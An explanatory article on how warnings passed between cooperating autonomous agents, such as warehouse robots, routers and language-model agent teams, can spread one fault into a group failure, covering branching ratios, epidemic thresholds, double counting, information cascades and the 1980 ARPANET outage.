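# How Alerts Between Cooperating Autonomous Agents Can Turn One Fault into a Group Failure

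## What does it mean for one fault to become a group failure?

Cooperating autonomous machines and programs often warn one another of trouble. A warehouse robot that encounters a spill alerts the other robots in the building, and a network router that loses a connection notifies its neighbours. These warnings usually protect the group because members can react to a danger they have not encountered. Sometimes, though, a warning spreads one member's fault to the rest. This can cause a group failure, which is the loss of the service or safety that the members should provide together.

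In a hypothetical warehouse with fifty robots, each robot raises a false stop alert on 1% of days, independently of the others. If an alert stops only the robot that raised it, an average of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 robots stop each day, and the work hardly suffers. If an alert from any robot stops all fifty, the fleet runs only on days when no robot raises a false alert. Each robot has a 0.99 probability of raising none, so the probability that all fifty raise none is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. The whole fleet stops on the remaining 39.5% of days, or about 144 days a year. That averages about 20 robot-stops a day, some forty times as many as before, even though each robot is just as reliable.

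| Robots in the fleet | Average robot-stops a day, alerts not shared | Days on which the whole fleet stops, alerts shared | Average robot-stops a day, alerts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39.5% | 20 |
| 200 | 2 | 86.6% | 173 |

While the fleet is small, the loss from shared alerts grows roughly with the square of its size, because each new robot can both raise false alerts and be stopped by them. Better sensors offer limited help, because bringing the fifty-robot fleet back to a false stop on 1% of days would require each robot to raise a false alert only about once in 5,000 days, or nearly fourteen years.

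The calculation leaves out the rule's purpose, which is to stop robots that can't yet see a hazard. If a person steps into an aisle and only one scanner has a clear view, the other forty-nine robots stop before they could have seen anything. The calculation also assumes that every alert reaches every robot and that every robot obeys. In real systems, an alert's reach depends on how many receivers act on it and pass it on.

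### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions that trace back to a joint committee of 1980. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

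Suppose one robot has a scratch on the window of its laser scanner. This fault lies dormant until low sunlight hits the scratch at a bad angle. The robot's map then shows an obstacle where the floor is clear, and that false entry is the error. If the robot never drives down that aisle, later scans overwrite the entry and the error causes no failure, as is true of many errors. If the robot does reach the aisle, it stops and sends out an alert about an obstacle that does not exist. This is a failure, though a small one, because the robot is no longer delivering correct service.

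Avižienis and colleagues explain that system A fails when an error inside it reaches the service it provides to system B. To B, that failure is an external fault, and it carries the error into B. An external fault can harm B only if B has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that allows the external one to do harm. In the warehouse, the vulnerability is the rule that any alert stops every robot. Although engineers wrote that rule deliberately and for safety, it counts as a fault because the taxonomy includes well-meant design decisions that cause trouble. Avižienis and colleagues add that people often recognise such decisions as faults only after a failure.

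The same work defines trust as accepted dependence, without reference to psychology. B depends on A to the extent that A's dependability affects B's own. This can range from complete independence to a case where any failure of A makes B fail too. The less able B is to tolerate A's failures, the more it trusts A, even if nobody decided that it should. By this measure, each warehouse robot trusts forty-nine others completely. Having the robots wait for several reports before acting would reduce that trust, but it would also slow their response.

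A detector can give a false alarm, signaling a loss that has not happened, or it can fail to signal a real one. The fifty-robot sum counts only false alarms, so making the robots slower to raise alerts would improve the sum but might leave a real hazard unreported.

### Agents, alerts and escalation

An agent is a software or hardware system that senses, decides and acts without a human approving each step. An alert is a message in which one agent tells others about a fault, a danger or a change in its own state. A relayed alert is one that an agent passes on without having observed the trouble itself. A protective response is any action an agent takes to keep itself or the system safe, such as stopping, disconnecting, retrying or asking for help. In many group failures, nearly all the damage comes from protective responses rather than from the original fault.

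Escalation is a step to a stronger response. A warehouse robot might log a strange reading, then warn its neighbours, then slow down, then stop. Writers on war and markets also use the word for rivals who answer each other's moves with harsher ones. That is a different problem, since the agents here serve the same purpose.

Agents are coordinated, in the sense used here, when messages or shared rules link what they do, even if they have no common plan. Fifty robots that halt together are coordinated by a single line in their software, though none of them aims at a standstill. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) likewise write of agents "planning" and "coordinating", and state that they do not mean to imply human-like cognition. Their agents are built on large language models, the programs behind conversational AI,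 which organisations have begun to equip with tools and memory and use in teams. The robot example illustrates their conclusion that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", which they reach even though they consider only teams controlled by one organisation, with no rivals present.

### Cascade, common cause or coincidence

When several agents fail on the same day, there are three quite different explanations, and each calls for a different repair.

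In a cascade, one agent's failure or reaction causes the next agent's. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a vocabulary for car electronics from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), similarly defines a cascading failure as one in which an element fails from a root cause and then causes another element to fail. The fleet stop is a cascade of one step, since the scratched scanner stops one robot and that robot's alert stops the rest.

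In a common-cause failure, the same cause reaches each agent directly. For example, a faulty software update could freeze all fifty robots at midnight without any robot affecting another. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes these as failures that would otherwise be considered independent but result from a single cause, and notes that they make redundancy less effective.

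Coincident independent failures have separate causes and happen together by chance. If the fifty robots don't share alerts, three or more will raise false alerts on the same day on about 1.4% of days, or five days a year. A manager who sees three robots down on one of those days may well look for a link that doesn't exist.

One can test whether alerts spread a failure by asking whether the other agents would have kept working without the messages between them. If the cause was a bad update, or several faults that coincided by chance, they would have failed anyway. In the warehouse example, suppose low sun dazzles all fifty scanners on the same 1% of days, causing false alerts. The average loss is then 0.5 robot-stops a day whether or not the robots share alerts. Sharing increases the loss when the faults are separate, because one robot's false alert then stops others that would have kept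 working.

Some events involve both cascading and common-cause failures. ISO states that common-cause failures are not cascading failures, but that a cascading failure may be the root cause of one. For example, a failed cooling fan might disable a charging controller, which is a cascading failure, and the failed controller might then leave every robot without power, which is a common-cause failure.

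Common causes also undermine the checks that engineers install against cascades. ISO describes a system that compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system reports nothing. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical case where five fraud-detection agents derive from the same language model. The model misclassifies a certain pattern of wording, so all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement makes the result look safe. Independent confirmation is evidence that does not come from the source that raised an alert. A second agent with the same defect can appear to provide it when it does not.

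### Three routes from an alert to a group failure

One way a fault can spread is through a false alert that the receiving agents believe, meaning only that they act as if it were true. This happens with the fifty robots and in a supply chain that Reid and colleagues invented to illustrate the danger. A forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A purchasing agent places rush orders for materials. A production-planning agent receives the forecast, along with confirmation that the materials are on their way, and rearranges the factory. A logistics agent then books trucks and warehouse space in three states. The planning agent's two messages agree with each other, but both come from the same misreading. Each later step also makes the forecast look better supported, because there are now real orders and truck bookings consistent with it. The message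 in this example is a forecast, not a warning of danger, but a false alarm could spread through the chain in the same way.

A true alert can also lead to a group failure. Suppose a robot reports a real spill in aisle 4, and every robot heading there switches to aisle 5, the shortest detour. Aisle 5 can take ten robots at a time, but forty arrive, and the warehouse jams. More accurate sensors would not have helped, because the report was already accurate. Each robot's detour was sensible given the information it had, which did not include the other robots' detours.

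Reid and colleagues imagine a case that lies between these two routes. During a power cut, a grid-management agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger of collapse but still too weak for a full load. A public-communications agent takes the word to mean repaired and tells residents that they may use power normally. Thousands of appliances come on at once and the substation fails again. The grid agent's report was true, and even the false message to residents would have done little harm if they had responded at different times.

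On the last route, processing the alert breaks the receiver, and what the alert reports hardly matters. An alert might contain a value that the receiving program cannot handle, causing it to crash. Alerts might also arrive faster than the receiver can process them, leaving no capacity for its ordinary job. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the alert is the external fault and the weakness in the receiving program is the vulnerability. Checking whether the alert is true doesn't protect a program that has to read the alert to check it. Fleets often run identical software, which gives every member the same weakness. If one message crashes all fifty robots directly, they have a common-cause failure. If each crash sets off new alerts that crash more robots, they also have a cascade.

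### Positive feedback and tight coupling

Whether a disturbance stays small depends a good deal on two properties of the system around it. One is positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. The basic fleet example has no feedback, since one alert causes one general stop and nothing further. Suppose instead that robots stop only for obstacles they detect themselves. Each stop then makes another more likely, because a stopped robot blocks the aisle, and the robot behind it detects an obstacle, stops, and blocks more of the aisle.

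Designers want alerts to produce negative feedback, where the response removes the cause. A congestion warning slows the robots near a busy junction, the crowd thins, and the warnings stop. The same warning can produce positive feedback if the slowed robots hold up those behind them. Agreement can also reinforce itself. According to Reid and colleagues, the more agents in a language-model group agree, the more pressure the rest face to conform, and the group can reach a firm consensus on a claim in which no agent had much confidence at the start.

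The other property is tight coupling, a term the sociologist Charles Perrow applied to accidents. In *Normal accidents*, Perrow (1999) writes that processes in a tightly coupled system cannot wait, their order is fixed, only one method will reach the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. A disturbance spreads before anyone understands it, and for a time the operators or safety systems may make it worse. A fleet that halts within a second of any alert, in a warehouse with no other way to move goods, fits most of that description.

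Loose coupling leaves room to absorb a mistake. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of air traffic control. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the interactions between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct an error in time. The warehouse could do something similar. If it had ten zones of five robots, and each alert stopped only its own zone, each zone would stop on 4.9% of days.

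Perrow doubts that engineers can prevent such failures by adding warnings and safeguards, which he argues make a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. One example is the 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues cite the same accident and accept his argument as it applies to redundancy. But they reject his conclusion that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, because engineers can also simplify and decouple those systems. The warehouse example supports them, at least on false alerts. Zoning needs no additional sensor or backup, and it cuts the average loss from about 20 robot-stops a day to about 2.5, though a robot in the next zone would no longer be alerted to a real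 spill.

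## Why does one agent's alarm spread instead of dying out?

In the warehouse example, every robot receives every alert directly. In most large groups, an agent can reach only some of the others, so an alert travels further only if the agents that receive it pass it on. How far it spreads depends on how many new alerts each alert causes.

### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, R, is the average number of further alerts that each alert causes. Suppose each robot's radio reaches ten others, and each of those relays an alert 8% of the time. Then R = 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. One false alert causes an average of 0.8 relayed alerts, which cause 0.64 more, then 0.51, and so on. The average total, including the original, is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 alerts. If the robots relay 12% of the time instead, R is 1.2. The tenth round of relaying then contains an average of about six alerts, and the twentieth about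 38. The growth slows only when few robots are left that have not yet received the alert.

The spread threshold is R = 1, where each alert triggers one more on average. Just below it, a small increase in R greatly increases the number of alerts. One false alert leads to an average total of 2 alerts at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. A fleet at R = 0.9 would see ten times as many alerts if its robots became 10% more likely to relay them.

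Even when the ratio is above 1, an alert can die out by chance. In the example with R = 1.2, about two-thirds of false alerts do, usually because the first few robots happen not to relay them. A fleet can therefore be above the threshold and still run for months with only harmless false alerts.

### From an average to a network

In the calculation above, every robot has ten neighbours. In a real network some agents have many links and others few, so the number that replaces "ten" depends on the whole pattern of links. Mathematicians worked out how to calculate this number for infectious diseases and computer viruses, and the same equations apply to alerts.

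An agent counts as alerted while it is acting on an alert and passing it on. In each round, an alert crosses a link from an alerted agent to a neighbour with probability β, and an alerted agent returns to normal with probability δ. The adjacency matrix A is a table of who hears whom, in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i receives messages from agent j and 0 otherwise. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, use an equation of 2008 for pᵢ(t), the probability that agent i is alerted in round t:

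pᵢ(t+1) = 1 − [1 − (1 − δ)pᵢ(t)] × ∏ⱼ [1 − βAᵢⱼpⱼ(t)]

The first bracket is the probability that the agent is already normal or returns to normal. The product is the probability that no neighbour alerts it. Multiplying these terms assumes that the neighbours' states are independent, which causes some error.

While alerts are rare, the probabilities are small, and the product of any two of them is small enough to ignore. The equation then reduces to:

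pᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)pᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ(t)

An agent's chance of being alerted at the next step is approximately what remains of its current chance plus what its neighbours add. For all agents together, this is p(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] p(t), where I is the identity matrix.

Multiplying a list of probabilities by A replaces each agent's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. For certain lists, this only scales the whole list by a constant, which is an eigenvalue of A. The largest eigenvalue in size is ρ(A), and its list is the pattern that comes to dominate as the rounds go by. In that pattern, alerts multiply each round by 1 − δ + βρ(A). They grow if this factor exceeds 1, which means:

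βρ(A) > δ

If every agent has the same number of links, ρ(A) is that number. An alerted agent stays alerted for 1/δ rounds on average, so each of its links carries the alert about β/δ times, and βρ(A)/δ acts as the branching ratio. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, call this quantity the effective strength and compare it with R₀, the number of new cases that one case of a disease causes. They find the same tipping point if each agent reacts only once and ignores the alert afterwards. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) derives this tipping point by adding up the alerts that could travel along every possible path from one starting agent. The sum becomes infinite exactly when β/δ reaches 1/ρ(A).

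Suppose there are five agents, with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. In a full mesh, every agent has a two-way link with every other, so ρ(A) = 4 and alerts grow by a factor of 1 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1 each round. In a star, four agents communicate only with a fifth in the middle. If the middle agent has the value 2 and the others have 1, replacing each agent's value with the sum of its neighbours' values changes the middle value to 4 and the others to 2. Every value doubles, so ρ(A) = 2. The growth factor in the star is therefore 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, which means alerts shrink each round.

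| Arrangement of five agents | Links | ρ(A) | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 10 two-way | 4 | 1.1 |
| Star | 4 two-way | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-way ring | 5 two-way | 2 | 0.9 |
| One-way ring | 5 one-way | 1 | 0.8 |
| One-way chain | 4 one-way | 0 | 0.7 |

The agents in every row are equally likely to believe an alert, and only the connections between them differ. A star's ρ(A) is the square root of the number of outer agents, so at these rates the test predicts growth even in a star once it has ten outer agents.

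### How accurate the threshold is

In a group of five, chance matters about as much as the growth factor. A lone alert in the full mesh has a 20% probability of disappearing in the first round, because its sender returns to normal with probability 0.3 and all four neighbours escape it with probability 0.9^4, or about 0.66. An exact calculation, which follows every possible number of alerted agents, shows that the alert lasts about 12 rounds on average before disappearing, compared with 3.3 rounds if nobody relays it. Hoang and Nguyen's equation instead predicts that alerts in the mesh continue indefinitely, settling at a level where about 31% of the agents are alerted at any time.

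In any finite group with these rules, the last alerted agent eventually returns to normal. Above the threshold, this can take a very long time, growing exponentially with the size of the group, according to Cantwell and Moore (2025) in *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks*. They also explain that the simple threshold is inaccurate because a newly alerted agent was alerted by a neighbour that is probably still alerted, which leaves it at least one fewer neighbour to alert. For a network in which every agent has three neighbours and returns to normal at a rate of 1, the simple calculation gives a critical β of 1/3. A better approximation, which treats each linked pair exactly, gives 1/2, but even that differs noticeably from simulations.

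The error is on the safe side. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) shows that the true threshold is never below 1/ρ(A), even if the links are one-way. An engineer who keeps β/δ below 1/ρ(A) can therefore expect alerts to die out, while a group somewhat above that value may or may not sustain them. *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2016) points out that the star is one of the cases in which 1/ρ(A) is too strict a limit.

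Testing one part of a network in isolation can make it look safer than it is. Hoang and Nguyen prove that a community inside a larger network never has a lower threshold than the whole. They illustrate this with a map of contacts among 369 residents of Haslemere, an English town, whom they divide into eight communities. Two of the communities have thresholds of 0.315 and 0.391, so neither could sustain an infection alone at the β/δ they chose, 0.296. Both stayed infected because the infection kept arriving from the other six. Hoang and Nguyen calculated this from the model's equation instead of simulating individual infections, so it shows what the model implies, not what happened in Haslemere. In a warehouse, a zone where false alerts always die out during a separate trial may sustain them after engineers link it to the other zones.

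### Errors that pass through once

The last row of the table shows a serious limit of the eigenvalue test. In a one-way chain, each agent sends messages only to the next, much as in the supply chain that Reid and colleagues invented. An alert cannot return to an agent that has already handled it, so it cannot keep circulating, and ρ(A) is 0 however long the chain is.

But an error can still travel the whole length of the chain. Suppose the five agents nearly always believe what they hear (β = 0.9) and δ is still 0.3. Each agent passes the error on before returning to normal with a probability of about 0.97, so the error reaches the last agent at least 88% of the time, even though the growth factor is still only 0.7.

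*Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves the general rule for one-way links. The eigenvalue is 0 if no path leads back to its starting point, 1 if the network has loops but none of them overlap, and greater than 1 if some do. The test detects whether an alert can return through a loop and trigger more alerts, but it reveals little about how many agents a single pass will affect.

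A branching hierarchy widens the gap between predicted and actual spread. Suppose one agent instructs three others, each of those instructs three more, and the next layer does the same, for a total of 40 agents in four layers. If every agent adopts whatever it receives, passes it on and clears it a round later, a single error at the top affects 1, 3, 9 and then 27 agents before it vanishes. The error reaches every agent, even though the predicted growth factor for this network is 0.

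Drysdale and Johnson (2024), in *The Connection between Non-normality and Trophic Coherence in Directed Graphs*, found the same behaviour in simulations. They infected a random 5% of a network's members. A healthy member then became infected for one step if it received a link from an infected one. In neatly layered networks the infection died out, but in networks with enough loops it persisted indefinitely among a substantial share of members. A related calculation for layered networks showed a temporary surge before the decline. They compare this to a rumour that reaches most of a system and then disappears. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) examined real networks from many disciplines and found that the strong one-way structure behind such surges is common.

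An alert may cause a group failure by passing through the agents just once. If forty delivery trucks leave for the wrong city, the group has failed even if no agent still treats the order as valid an hour later. In a one-way system, an engineer should therefore count how many agents an error can reach and with what probability, and use the eigenvalue test only for systems with loops.

### Agents that wait for several alerts

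In the models described so far, each alert acts independently, so an agent with two alerted neighbours has two chances to adopt the alert. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* describes this as simple contagion. In complex contagion, an agent's decision depends on how many of its neighbours, or what fraction of them, have already reacted.

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, explained why small shocks occasionally set off very large cascades. In his model, each agent reacts once a set fraction of its neighbours has reacted. If that fraction is one third, an agent with three neighbours reacts to a single alert, while an agent with ten neighbours needs four, since three would be only 30%.

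*Local cascades induced global contagion* gives the names that Watts used: an agent is "vulnerable" if one reacting neighbour is enough to set it off, and "stable" if it needs more. A lone alert can begin to spread only through vulnerable agents, which leads back to the branching ratio. Let P(k) be the share of agents with k links, v(k) the share of those that are vulnerable, and z the average number of links. An alert that travels along a random link is k times as likely to arrive at an agent with k links as at an agent with one, and it can leave by the other k − 1. The branching ratio is therefore:

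R = Σₖ k(k − 1)v(k)P(k) / z

*Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives R = 1 as the cascade condition for a single starting agent. If every agent has exactly three links and the threshold is one third, all are vulnerable and R = 3 × 2/3 = 2. If engineers add one link to every agent, each needs two alerts out of four, so none is vulnerable and R drops to 0.

Extra links can therefore help or hinder an alarm's spread, depending on the rule agents use to react. If an agent reacts to any alert, more links always increase its exposure, as in the fifty-robot fleet. If it reacts only when a certain fraction of its neighbours send alerts, adding a quiet neighbour lowers that fraction and makes a reaction less likely. The table shows an agent whose neighbours each send a false alert on 1% of days, independently of one another.

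| Neighbours | Chance of a false reaction if any alert is enough | Alerts needed with a threshold of one third | Chance of a false reaction with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1 | 3.0% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 2 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4 | 0.0002% |

Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* explains that large cascades in Watts's model occur only when the average number of links per agent falls between two limits. Below about one link per agent, the network breaks into separate pieces that an alert cannot cross. Above an upper limit, which depends on the threshold, most agents have so many stable neighbours that they resist the alarm. Adding links to a sparse network can therefore make large cascades possible before further links prevent them.

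This protection can also block true alerts. If only one robot can see a person in the aisle, a neighbour with ten links ignores its alert. Some false alerts can still spread, because *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that large cascades occur at any threshold if enough agents start them. Low sun could trigger such a cascade by dazzling many scanners at once. The tiny probability in the last row also holds only if the neighbours' alerts are independent. An agent gains no protection by waiting for four alerts if all four repeat the same one.

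### One alert, counted several times

Suppose an aisle is blocked 1% of the time. A robot's scanner detects 90% of blockages and gives a false alarm in 5% of clear aisles. In 10,000 checks, the scanner produces 90 true alerts from 100 blocked aisles and 495 false alerts from 9,900 clear ones. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are true, so after one alert, the probability that the aisle is blocked is about 15%.

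The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the alert, the odds of a blockage are 1 to 99. An alert is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely in a blocked aisle as in a clear one, so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. If another robot with an independent scanner also reports a blockage, that multiplies the odds by 18 again.

Now suppose three neighbours relay the same original alert, and the receiver takes them for three independent observations. It multiplies the odds by 18 three times:

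1/99 × 18 × 18 × 18 ≈ 59

Odds of 59 to 1 mean a 98% belief that the aisle is blocked. But the relays contain no new evidence, so the aisle is still blocked only 15% of the time. A fleet that stops whenever its belief passes 90% would stop here, and 85% of such stops would be unnecessary.

Inflated confidence also makes the error harder to correct. Suppose the receiver then checks the aisle with its own scanner, which is as accurate as the first, and finds the aisle clear. The probability of a blockage should fall to about 2%, but a receiver that counted one alert three times still puts it at 86%, so it overrules the only independent evidence it has.

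Engineers who combine measurements from many sensors call this problem rumour propagation. *Decentralized Data Fusion*, by Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, calls it "data incest" and says that tracking which information the estimates share is generally cumbersome and sometimes impossible. Relays are one cause, but measurements can also depend on one another because robots share the same map, starting assumptions or sources of noise, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

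Loops make the problem much worse. *State Estimation* (2026) describes connected robots that take turns sending each other their estimates, with each robot combining what it receives as if it were independent. Suppose two robots each measure a pallet's position once, with a typical error of 1 metre. An estimate's precision is one divided by the square of its typical error, so both robots start with a precision of 1. Combining independent estimates adds their precisions. The first message correctly raises the receiver's precision to 2, because it now has two measurements. Its reply raises the other robot's precision to 1 + 2 = 3, although there are still only two measurements. The figure continues through 5, 8 and 13, and reaches 144 after ten messages. The robot now calculates its typical error as 8 centimetres. Its true typical error is 73 centimetres, and further exchanges cannot reduce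 it below the 71 centimetres that two measurements allow.

### Covariance intersection

A group can avoid this overconfidence without knowing which information its members share. The best-known method is covariance intersection, which Noack, Sijs and colleagues credit to Julier and Uhlmann, who introduced it in 1997. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it replaces the sum of the precisions with a weighted average:

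1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x/P = ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and designers usually choose it to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. The two robots with variances of 1 now get 1/P = ω + (1 − ω) = 1. Neither robot's estimate of its typical error falls below 1 metre, however many messages they exchange. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same pair of numbers to show that the method does not report a gain in precision that might come only from information the two estimates share.

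Covariance intersection preserves consistency, which means that an estimate's stated uncertainty is no smaller than its real uncertainty. This guarantee holds regardless of what information the two estimates share, as long as each was consistent to begin with. The method does not correct false readings, so a robot that has a broken scanner and overstates its accuracy can still mislead the others.

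The same idea works for alerts. If each of the three relays gets a weight of one third, each multiplies the odds by the cube root of 18, and all three together multiply the odds by 18. The receiver's belief is then 15%, which is correct.

However, the method also discounts independent evidence. Two robots that each took their own measurement could have reduced the typical error to 71 centimetres, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1 metre. Three independent scanners that all report a blockage would justify 98% confidence, but the equal weights would still give 15%. Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck accept in *Inverse Covariance Intersection* that the original method may be too conservative, and they examine a less cautious alternative. The loss is smaller if the estimates complement each other. If one robot locates the pallet with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south,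 and another has the opposite strengths, equal weights give a variance of 1.8 in both directions. It would be 0.9 if the robots knew their errors were independent.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that robots start differently where possible, by exchanging what each new measurement added instead of their complete estimates, because the additions are closer to independent. It also advises engineers to compare a system's estimated errors with its actual errors. A persistent mismatch suggests that the engineers have overlooked some dependence.

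### Correct reasoning that still goes wrong

Double counting is a mistake in reasoning, but a group can also follow a false alarm even when every member reasons correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this mechanism in 1992 and named it an information cascade. The term is narrower than "cascade" as engineers use it, and means that agents choose the same action regardless of their own evidence, because the actions of others outweigh it.

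*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) is a later review of the theory by the same three economists and Omer Tamuz. Its basic model is easy to apply to robots. In the robot version, an aisle is equally likely to be blocked or clear, and robots arrive one at a time and choose to stop or go. Each robot has a private sensor reading that is right with probability p, and it can see what earlier robots did but not their readings.

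The first robot follows its reading, so its action reveals that reading to everyone. The second robot does the same as the first if its own reading agrees. If its reading disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and it picks at random. If both robots stop, the third can infer that the first measured a blockage and that the second probably did too. Even if the third robot's own reading shows a clear aisle, the evidence favours stopping, so it stops. Its action therefore carries no information about its reading. Every later robot is in the same position as the third, so it stops too. If the first two robots choose differently, their actions cancel out and the third follows its own reading, as the first did.

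Bikhchandani and colleagues give the probability that the group settles on the right action as p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. With sensors that are right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), this is about 75%. A fleet of fifty such robots would be wrong about a quarter of the time, hardly better than the 30% for a single robot. If the same fifty robots shared their readings and followed the majority, they would be wrong well under 1% of the time. The fleet does worse without sharing because the readings of all but the first few robots never reach the others.

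A better sensor on the first robot can make the group less accurate. If that sensor is slightly more accurate than the rest, the second robot should follow the first whatever its own sensor shows, and so should every later robot. The fleet then depends on one sensor and is right about 70% of the time instead of 75%.

An information cascade leaves the group less certain than double counting does. Robots in a cascade treat the long line of stopped robots ahead as little evidence, so their confidence stays at about 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such cascades fragile because one new reading that everyone can see may break them. Robots that double count treat each relayed message as new evidence, so they become more certain with every message, and a single contrary reading makes little difference.

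The extreme result depends on agents deciding in sequence, seeing each other's actions but not the readings behind them, and having only coarse choices, such as stop or go. If a robot can slow down by any amount, a small change in its reading usually changes its speed, so others can learn from that speed and evidence keeps accumulating. This can fail, for example when only an exactly correct choice earns any reward. The basic model also assumes that each robot knows how accurate the others are and that one robot's choice does not alter the consequences for another.

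Machines often break these assumptions. Many respond at the same moment, and most could send a reading as easily as a decision. But if an alert contains only the word "stop", or a relay forwards the conclusion without the original measurement, the receiving agents can't see the reading behind it, just as in the model. Designers can avoid this part of the problem more easily than people can, because a robot's sensor reading is already in a form it can send.

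### What a map of the links leaves out

The threshold models start from a map of which agents affect which. Electrical engineers have objected that such a map can be badly misleading for power grids. When a substation fails, power redistributes over the whole network according to the laws of electricity, rather than passing to the nearest substations, so one failure can overload a distant line and leave a neighbouring one idle.

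Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well measures based only on a map of the grid predict the size of a blackout. They simulated the loss of up to ten substations at a time in 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America and in a standard test network. They chose the substations at random or targeted them in four ways, such as by number of links or by the amount of power they carried. For each case, they compared the map-based measures, including the share of generators that an average point in the network could no longer reach, with the blackout size in a simulation that included electrical flows and automatic disconnections.

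Across all simulations in the 40 areas, the correlation between lost connections and blackout size was 0.477, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.62 depending on the method for choosing substations. Many disturbances that cut off fewer than 10% of connections still produced very large blackouts. The weakest points in a grid also differed by measure. They were substations on many shortest paths when measured by average distance across the network, those with many links when measured by lost connections, and those that carried the most power in the blackout simulation. Removing ten of the busiest substations blacked out an average of 72% of the load, compared with 20% for ten random ones and 5% for the ten least busy. An earlier map-based study had argued that attacks on lightly loaded substations could cause disproportionately large failures.

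The comparison is also limited because Hines and colleagues tested one kind of model against another, not against real blackouts. Their electrical simulation simplifies the equations and gives every line an overload relay, which real high-voltage lines do not always have. It is still much closer than the other model to how a grid works, and the main objection does not depend on the exact correlation.

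The objection has less force for alerts than for electricity, because a message travels from sender to receiver along a link. But it applies fully to what agents do after receiving it. When forty robots avoid a spill and jam aisle 5, the harm spreads through floor space, and a map of their radio links would not show it. A fixed β is also doubtful if agents become more likely to react as their load rises or as more of their neighbours agree.

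The models still have narrower uses. Hines and colleagues found that the map-based measures and the blackout simulation showed similar trends on average, such as greater damage from targeted attacks than from random failures. For messages, a designer can use βρ(A) > δ to compare two wirings of the same agents, or to estimate how far relaying must fall before alerts stop sustaining themselves. Both uses require values for β and δ, which researchers have begun to estimate even for teams of language-model agents. Predicting the size of a particular failure also requires a model of how the agents' responses affect the floor, road or grid they share.

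## How have status messages brought down whole networks?

Machines in a communications network constantly exchange status messages that report, for example, which machines are working and which routes are slow, so that the rest of the network can send traffic around a failure. At least three times, these messages have instead turned a small fault into a network-wide outage: in the ARPANET in 1980, AT&T's long-distance telephone network in 1990, and Amazon's S3 storage service in 2008.

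### ARPANET, 27 October 1980

The ARPANET, the precursor of the internet, linked research computers for the US Department of Defense. Small computers called Interface Message Processors (IMPs) passed its traffic from site to site. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) is a first-hand account of the failure from Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that ran the network.

Each IMP sent a routing update between one and twelve times a minute. The update listed the IMP's working neighbours and the average delay on the line to each. Any IMP that received a new update recorded it and sent a copy to all its neighbours, including the one it came from. This method, called flooding, normally delivered an update to every IMP in about a tenth of a second.

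Flooding needs a stopping rule, or copies of an update would circulate forever. Each update therefore carried a sequence number, one higher than the last from the same source. An IMP passed on an update only if its number was newer than the last one accepted from that source. A second copy failed this test, so each IMP passed on each update only once and the copies stopped circulating.

The sequence numbers had only six binary digits, or bits, so they ran from 0 to 63 and then began again at 0. The IMPs couldn't simply treat the larger number as the newer one, because the 0 that follows 63 would look old. Instead, number n counted as newer than number m if either of these conditions held:

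n > m and n − m ≤ 32

n < m and m − n > 32

If the 64 numbers are arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock, the rule treats n as newer than m when n is less than half a turn ahead. When the two are exactly half a turn apart, the larger number counts as newer. This works as long as all the numbers in circulation are close together, as they should have been at a dozen updates a minute.

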